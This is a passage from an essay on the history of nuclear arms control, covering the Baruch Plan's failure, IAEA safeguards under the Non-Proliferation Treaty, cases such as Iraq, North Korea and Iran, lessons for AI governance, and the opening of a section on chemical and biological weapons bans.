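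States and companies could do the rest under license and light inspection, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. With somewhat less confidence, the board also allowed large power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel mixed with another isotope to make it useless in a bomb. The authority would have to make this fuel in dangerous plants that also generated power, about one kilowatt for each kilowatt from the safe reactors. About half of all atomic power would therefore remain an international monopoly.

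Under international ownership, inspectors would no longer need evidence of a state's intent. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors who found a new mine would still have to find out where the ore was going. Under the plan, only the authority could mine uranium, so any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said. The board called such a mine a "red light" in Atomic Archive's transcript, and said the same of any national plutonium reactor. An innocent state would have no reason to build anything that looked like a violation.

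The board also thought the authority should do research, including on weapons, because an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize a new route to the bomb. The enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but the board pointed out that no law of nature required this. The authority had to be the first to know if someone found a smaller method. Interesting work would also help it recruit good scientists.

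The board estimated that a state seizing the authority's plants on its territory would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Other states would notice the seizure immediately, so they would have nearly all of that time to respond. The board also estimated that a state diverting the fuel from a single denatured power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

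The plan was less clear about what other nations would do with that time. According to Atomic Archive's text, the authority could not defend its plants against the country they were in, and a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The board relied instead on spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others could seize those on theirs and avoid falling behind.

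This would restore the balance without punishing anyone. Fred Iklé later considered that a poor deterrent, since a cheater who risks no penalty loses nothing by trying. The plan was more coherent than his objection suggests, because the red light was supposed to make detection nearly certain, but it made no allowance for a state that prepared in secret before seizing a plant.

The denatured fuel was another weak point. The board admitted that a state with enough skill could remove the added isotope, and other scientists criticized the idea soon after the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it a speculative technical fix that has not held up. The board also left some political questions open, including what would happen to the existing American bombs and when the United States would stop making more.

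### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the board and rewrote its plan with his own advisers, who knew little about atomic energy. He presented the revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946.

Baruch kept the authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was penalties for having a bomb or bomb material, seizing the authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its permission. In the speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded these penalties and insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under the United Nations Charter,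 each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block action, so the Soviet Union could otherwise have vetoed its own punishment.

Baruch thought a long debate would be too dangerous. He warned that a state might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared secretly. His argument for penalties made sense by the board's own logic. If cheating has a 90 percent chance of being detected and is worth 10 when it goes undetected, a state that faces no penalty gains 1 on average by cheating, but a penalty of about 1.2 turns that average gain into a loss.

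The veto was a poor issue for Baruch to insist on, however. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all argued that the veto hardly mattered. They reasoned that the only serious penalty for a great power was war, and that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other members could go to war without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had made abolishing the veto so prominent that he could not easily give it up, and the Soviet Union could publicly defend the veto as a matter of principle.

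### Who gives up what first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan on June 19. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organize the exchange of information and see that states kept the agreement.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
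|---|---|---|---|
| First major step | The authority takes control of raw materials | The authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them | States ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
| When the United States stops making bombs | Left to negotiation | After control and penalties are in effect | When the treaty takes effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The authority | The authority | States |
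| Who punishes violations | Not specified | International penalties, with no veto | Each state under its own laws; the Security Council veto remains |

The order of the steps mattered because either side could withdraw partway through. Under Baruch's plan, foreign surveyors would first find out what uranium the Soviet Union had. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would know more about which mines and plants to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

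Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its only nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept control of its own nuclear facilities, with no proven way to tell whether the Soviets were building a bomb there. American forces were demobilizing quickly and could not have defended Europe against the Red Army, so officials were unwilling to give up the bomb in return for a Soviet promise not to build one.

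Breaking the process into smaller steps would have reduced the risk for both sides but not removed it. The United States could rebuild bombs it had dismantled, but the Soviet Union could never make its mines secret again. A fair exchange would have had to compensate the Soviet Union for this difference while it still had no bomb.

The order of steps was already a problem in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which, like Baruch's plan, put control of raw materials first because nothing else would work without it. In Atomic Archive's text, the board promised Americans that the United States would be in a favorable position if the plan collapsed at any time during the transition. This argument was much better suited to Congress than to Moscow. The board left the order of the remaining steps for diplomats to negotiate, though it expected that order to decide whether other nations would accept the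 plan.

### The talks and the Soviet test

The negotiations failed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had by mid-1946 given up whatever hope it had in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, along with any information they could get about the American program.

The Soviet position did change slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out control. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

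The Commission voted on Baruch's proposals on December 31, 1946. Ten members voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that the Commission continued to meet, acknowledged a stalemate in its third report, and was still nominally negotiating when the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

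| Date | Event | Time before the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| May 1944 | Bohr meets Churchill | 5 years 3 months |
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant predict a short American lead | 4 years 11 months |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Stalin starts a crash program | 4 years |
| March 1946 | The board completes the Acheson-Lilienthal report | 3 years 5 months |
| June 1946 | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans | 3 years 2 months |
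| December 1946 | The Commission votes | 2 years 8 months |
| May 1948 | The Commission reports a stalemate | 1 year 3 months |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb | – |
| November 1949 | The talks end | 3 months after |

Negotiators had a little over three years from Baruch's speech to the Soviet test, and would have needed part of that time to set up the authority. The board expected the plan to take "a period of years" to be reasonably complete. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union slowed its bomb program during the talks. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

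### Why the plan failed

Soviet determination to have a bomb is probably the best-supported explanation. Stalin began the crash program ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The start of the program does not prove that Stalin would have refused every trade, but no document in the Wilson Center's collection shows him looking for one.

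American officials were also reluctant to lose their monopoly, in part because they misjudged how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. He thought its industry was too backward, and he was secretly buying up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of world uranium output. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from challenging Groves effectively.

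The Soviet Union could afford a bomb program more easily than Groves's supporters imagined. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, calculated that Soviet GDP in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so a program of the same size would have cost about 7 percent of one year's output. Those who accepted Groves's view had little reason to make painful concessions in 1946. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't".

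Espionage hurt the plan in two ways. Soviet agents had already obtained information from the Manhattan Project, which made American offers to share science less valuable. Then, in February 1946, a month before the Acheson-Lilienthal report, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, and public support for international control dropped. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy toward the Soviet Union. It may have brought the Soviet test forward, but Stalin had reason to want a bomb even without the spying.

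Relations between the two governments were also getting worse because of disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, which made every risk in the plan look larger. Even with better relations, inspections would have been a problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in other arms control talks, and in 1946 the United States could already use the information to choose targets for nuclear bombs.

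The dispute over the veto explains the least about the plan's failure, because Stalin's bomb program and the quarrel over who should disarm first would have remained even if Baruch had dropped the issue. Soviet leaders did have good reason to want a veto, since the United States and its allies dominated the Security Council. A Soviet scientific adviser predicted that any control agency would probably be American in practice.

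Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for enough separate reasons that removing one would not have saved it. Better-informed officials and a clearer process would probably not have been enough either. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, equal military power on both sides, or leaders who worried far more about a long arms race.

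### Whether a better offer might have worked

Oppenheimer blamed American diplomacy more. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He thought American leaders should have approached the Soviet government directly at the highest level, and he objected that they preached openness while guarding their own secrets. Summerscales adds that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before Baruch changed it. Wu also faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

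Truman could certainly have made a better offer by talking to Stalin privately, leaving the veto alone, and stopping bomb production while negotiations continued. Stopping production would have meant giving up less than most officials supposed, since the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. Unlike Baruch's offer, this one would at least have tested Soviet intentions.

But there is little evidence that Stalin would have accepted. Cautious interest in a report does not show that he would have let an international agency run mines and reactors on Soviet soil. By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks, and in 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer". The strongest version of his case may be that a more generous approach could have produced something smaller than international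 ownership, perhaps a limited exchange of information or a pause in production.

Others wanted to threaten the Soviet Union instead. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals favored preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten it. But American planners did not know where many of the targets were, and they had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The Red Army would probably have occupied much of Europe in response, so although the United States was the one country that might have enforced the plan alone, it would have had to start another world war to do so.

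An agreement would also have faced technical problems. The authority's first task was to control the world's uranium, which seemed possible when people knew of only a few rich deposits. By the 1950s, Summerscales notes, prospectors had found so much more that owning all the mines was no longer practical. The authority would have had to rely increasingly on its control of enrichment plants and reactors. When governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they gave it the more limited job of overseeing plants that states owned.

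### What a single case can teach

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode. The most hopeful is that a radical plan can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Officials who care mainly about national power may support such a plan, and their support can be decisive, but it may not last. Baruch and Truman both lost interest within months. Supporters also have different motives and change their minds. Stimson first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize in exchange for atomic information, then dropped this condition and argued for a direct agreement just before he retired.

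Experts and the public also influenced events but could not control them. The atomic scientists wrote the best plan and predicted the Soviet bomb more accurately than Groves did, but diplomats thought them naive, and they had no effective response when Truman appointed Baruch. In polls from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

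The remaining lessons are less encouraging. Secrecy led to bad decisions even inside the government. A war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, nearly thirty times as many as the country had at the end of that year. Improvisation, ambition and domestic politics shaped policy more than strategy did. A workable agreement is hard to reach even when the mood is favorable, and trying for one has drawbacks. The United States offended Britain and France by negotiating directly with Moscow in 1945, and any serious talks risked giving away information that would help the Soviet program.

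Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the plan's failure, because it is only one case and a single large shock could have changed the outcome. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. It is therefore safer to learn from how officials formed beliefs and made choices than from the fact that they failed. Historians also know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. The same caution applies to the claim that the failure was overdetermined, since that is a judgment about what would have happened under conditions nobody observed.

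The case is also an imperfect guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe listed these differences in 2021:

| | Nuclear technology in its early years | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States controlled and funded it | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Governments guarded the technology closely, though the basic science was widely known | More public, international and widely held |
| Economic role and spread | Uncertain value, and few sites | Already a major economic technology, with lower barriers to entry |
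| Visibility of the danger | Fairly easy to understand | Accident risks are subtler, depend more on theory and can sound fantastic |
| Difficulty of making it safe | Bombs and reactors do not adapt | Complex, adaptive systems may be harder to manage |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and controlling the supply chain disrupts little industry | Harder on both counts |
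| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack | No obvious plateau |

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe four differences in historical setting. The negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas a future technology may cause no visible disaster before governments have to act. But they thought that the great powers of 2021 had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and knew more about one another.

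The differences in ownership and economic role matter most for the 1946 plan. The board could propose an international monopoly on dangerous work because that work was confined to a few mines, plants and laboratories, and hardly anyone yet depended on it for a living. A similar monopoly over AI would mean taking a working industry away from private companies. Inspectors could also spot a violation only if they could tell a dangerous AI project from the many ordinary ones around it.

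## Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the plan for international ownership failed, governments settled on national ownership with inspections, which the plan's drafters had rejected. The legal basis for this arrangement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, more than 24 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. By then, five states had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

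### The bargain

The treaty treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so they may keep their weapons, but they must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA apply safeguards to all its nuclear material. In exchange, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the more advanced members agree to help it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The IAEA inspects only particular items in those three countries and selected facilities in the five nuclear powers, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

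The inspection system depends on the scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, a chokepoint that advocates of AI treaties hope to reproduce with advanced chips. Plutonium barely exists in nature. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share takes an industrial plant. So far only states have produced either material in quantity. But the same kinds of plant also make reactor fuel, so a member may lawfully enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as it declares the work and keeps the material in peaceful use. It can therefore acquire most of what it needs for a bomb without breaking the treaty.

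### How inspectors keep count

A state first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it. The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. For each area of the plant and each period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If the result is far from zero, someone has mismeasured, lost or stolen material. Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. These preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors lose it, they have to find and measure the material again.

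This system checks what a state declares, and Iraq exploited this by not declaring all its nuclear work. In the 1980s inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center about twice a year and correctly reported that no declared material was missing. Iraq was meanwhile working on enrichment in other buildings there and constructing a large secret plant elsewhere. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors were counting, and hoped to finish before they could respond. The 1991 Gulf War stopped the work. Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's program only afterward, when the Security Council gave them much wider access.

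In May 1997 the IAEA's board responded by approving the model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. An undeclared centrifuge factory is therefore a "red light" of the kind the 1946 board wanted. Inspectors may visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal the level of uranium enrichment. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can decline it.

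### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss of nuclear material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235). Some critics consider these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

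The time available depends on the form of the material. The glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each form into finished metal bomb components, and the agency's traditional timeliness goals follow roughly the same order.

| Material | Time to make metal components | Timeliness goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
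| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For the most dangerous materials, the detection time goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb components ready almost three weeks before the next one. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, IAEA guidance is that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The conversion time estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. A state without those preparations would take longer, but inspectors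 may not know whether a state has made them.

### A plant too large to measure

Counting works well for fuel assemblies, which inspectors can number and seal. It works much less well for liquids and powders. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, and a large one handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the designed capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho. With a measurement error of 1 percent, the annual uncertainty is

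0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and inspectors set their alarm to give a false alarm in 5 percent of years when nothing is taken. The alarm then sounds when about 132 kg seems to be missing. If someone takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 to about 6 percent. It reaches 95 percent only if someone takes about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. By the deterrence formula, a 6 percent chance of detection deters a state only if the penalty is more than 15 times the prize.

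Inspectors can improve these odds by closing the accounts more often. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1 percent error is less than 7 kg, and the chance of noticing a sudden theft of 8 kg rises to about one in three. But with a 5 percent false alarm rate each month, a plant with no theft has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monthly accounts are also less effective against slow theft. A badly calibrated instrument makes the same error each month, and that error can conceal the removal of two-thirds of a kilogram a month.

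For this reason, inspectors at such plants supplement accounting with other measures. They check the pipework during construction, before radiation makes it inaccessible. They watch the exits with cameras and radiation detectors, track the levels in the tanks almost continuously, analyze samples in an on-site laboratory, and remain at the plant while it runs. A thief would have to defeat several of these measures together. Discrepancies in the accounts can still go unresolved for years. In 2003 Japan announced that its smaller plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, then reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, which is more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA did not conclude that Japan had diverted any plutonium.

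### What inspectors caught and missed

South Africa built six bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, while it was outside the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, brought the country into the treaty in July 1991, and disclosed them only in March 1993. Inspectors then had to establish that nothing remained hidden, so they compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium still on hand. They found no sign that South Africa had kept any back. The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed, but it was probably not the main reason for disarming. The war in Angola was ending, the Soviet threat was receding, and the white government was preparing to share power.

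In North Korea, inspectors detected cheating from very small traces. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990. Chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images showed two apparent undeclared waste sites. The IAEA demanded access to the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

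A 1994 agreement with the United States kept North Korea in the treaty and froze its plutonium program for eight years, but the country left for good in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The other powers had more than 13 years to act between the IAEA's demand and the test. Better inspection would not have changed China's opposition to sanctions or Seoul's exposure to North Korean artillery in a war.

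Libya was the opposite case. It joined the treaty in 1975, but inspectors missed the centrifuges and bomb design it bought from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. American and British intelligence services penetrated the network, and in October 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi renounced the program that December, and inspectors verified that it had ended. In 2011, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

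Inspectors were right about Iraq the second time. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search teams found no such program either. The record includes two hidden programs that routine inspections missed, one that they exposed but nobody stopped, and one correct report that found no program but did not prevent a war. This record may be too favorable, because it leaves out any program that nobody has discovered.

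### Iran and breakout time

In August 2002 an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. Iran continued to enrich uranium despite the sanctions.

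Breakout time, in debates about Iran, usually means the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb; making the bomb itself would take longer. Breakout time depends heavily on how far Iran has already enriched its stock, because most of the effort comes early. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. The same amount is in 27 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, or in less than 2 kg enriched to 60 percent. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, uranium at 3.67 percent has already had nearly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, and uranium at 60 percent has had about 99 percent.

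Under the nuclear deal it made with six powers in July 2015, Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and kept no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. It also accepted daily access for inspectors and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

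The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 percent. In 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days, so a monthly inspection could come too late.

| Date | Enrichment program | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | About 19,000 installed centrifuges | 2–3 months |
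| While the deal's limits held | 3.67% enrichment and a small stock | At least 12 months |
| 2023 | Growing stock at 60% | About 12 days |
| November 2026 | Known plants wrecked; stock unverified | Unknown |

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, consistent with the IAEA's warning that Iran could make as many as ten bombs. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report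 says* (2026). The United States later joined the strikes.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attacks also ended the inspections that would have shown what was left. Iran suspended cooperation, but by November 2025 it had let inspectors into many undamaged facilities, the IAEA (2025) told its board. A second war began on February 28, 2026. The IAEA stopped all field inspections in Iran that month. In June it resumed them, but only at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel (IAEA, 2026).

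As of late November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. They did not know where the uranium was or exactly where the Isfahan plant stood, although diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network that the strikes had targeted. The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time by destroying centrifuges. But uranium enriched to 60 percent needs so little further enrichment that a small hidden plant could bring it to weapons grade, and nobody outside Iran can now measure the risk with much confidence.

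Iran has refused to admit inspectors, and its foreign ministry blames the strikes for this alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The strikes cannot explain the board's original finding, which came a day before the first strike and concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium at undeclared sites. Iran has a stronger case that readmitting inspectors is dangerous. The Associated Press reports that Iran cited American threats against its nuclear facilities and asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential. Iraq had a similar fear after 1991, and Iran's enemies have now bombed it twice.

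The board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, nearly 15 months after finding the breach. That delay was longer than even the one-year breakout time under the 2015 deal. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western powers explain that the board put off this mandatory report for more than a year to give Iran further chances to comply. States can act faster outside the board. Israel began military action one day after the finding, but the inspectors lost their access as a result.

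### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had tested them at the time. Nine states have them today, the five that the treaty recognizes plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the total has grown by only three since then. South Africa gave up its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

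The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states Kennedy warned of and today's nine is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing a possibility, based largely on which states would be able to build a bomb, and many of those states never firmly decided to build one. States with no interest in nuclear weapons could also join the treaty without giving up much, so its large membership partly reflects restraint that already existed.

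Alliances and money account for some of that restraint. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. Sweden had no such alliance, but it gave up its weapons program in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. South Korea and Taiwan pursued weapons after signing the treaty, and stopped in large part because the United States threatened to withdraw support they depended on. Argentina and Brazil did need inspections to trust each other, but they set up their own joint inspectorate in 1991, years before either joined the treaty.

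The treaty probably mattered most to states that would have wanted a bomb only if their neighbors got one. Inspections gave them some assurance that their neighbors were not building one, and membership gave them a reason to refuse domestic advocates of a weapon. The treaty also made outside pressure easier. When the United States demanded that South Korea cancel a reprocessing plant, it could ask South Korea to keep a promise, whereas without the treaty it would have looked like a great power protecting its monopoly. Nuclear suppliers also had common grounds for refusing to sell. No state has tested its first bomb while accepting full inspections under the treaty, but nobody can say precisely how much of the restraint was due to the treaty, because alliances and outside pressure operated in the same years and often on the same governments.

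### Withdrawal, vetoes and disarmament

A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it can lawfully build enrichment plants and accumulate nuclear material. Its withdrawal would alarm other states, but a country that already has highly enriched uranium may need only weeks to turn it into bomb components. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, and the other members have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid.

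The IAEA cannot punish violations, but its board can report them to the Security Council, where any of the five recognized nuclear powers can veto action. The board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight states abstaining. Arms Control Today judged the Council unlikely to act because of Russian and Chinese opposition. The Council met on October 27, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic.

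The negotiators of the 2015 deal had found a way around this problem. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 to reinstate six resolutions. This came close to the veto-proof penalties that Baruch had demanded in 1946, but the powers still did not agree to enforce the sanctions. Russia and China denied that they were legally back in force, and Iran did not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites.

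The treaty's five nuclear powers have kept only part of their side of the bargain. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of roughly 70,000 in the 1980s, but more than 50 years after the treaty took effect, none of the five has disarmed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. States without nuclear weapons complain that they accept inspections while the five treat disarmament as optional. The failure to disarm may not be what drives states to build bombs, since North Korea and Iran had more immediate enemies, but it does make other members less willing to accept new obligations, such as a compulsory Additional Protocol.

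Both disputes came up at the treaty's 2026 review conference in New York, which ended on May 22 as the third in a row without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

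The draft had already lost much of its content. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. According to the United Nations account, negotiators removed or weakened several passages, including those on the urgency of disarmament, no first use, a successor to New START and a halt to producing bomb material. They also removed references to North Korea's weapons program, apparently because Russia objected.

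All legal obligations remained in force after the failure, and inspectors can do their work without a conference document. But Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and Izumi Nakamitsu, the senior UN disarmament official, warned the five nuclear powers not to assume that other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs. The next review conference is due in 2031.

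## The bans on chemical and biological weapons

The bans on biological and chemical weapons apply to all their members equally, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep the nuclear weapons it forbids to everyone else. Biological weapons spread disease with bacteria, viruses or toxins, while chemical weapons poison people directly with substances such as the nerve agent sarin. Nearly every state has joined both bans. The chemical ban has an agency with inspectors and laboratories, but the biological ban has only an office of four people, who mostly run meetings and handle paperwork.

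### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links the decision to pressure over American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Nixon's advisers also thought germ weapons added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear ones. In July 1969, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. By November 2026 it had 189 members, according to Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

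Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. This rule rests on the general purpose criterion. As CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the criterion forbids everything relevant to the convention unless a member holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, but a flask of anthrax that is illegal in a weapons program can be legal in a vaccine laboratory.

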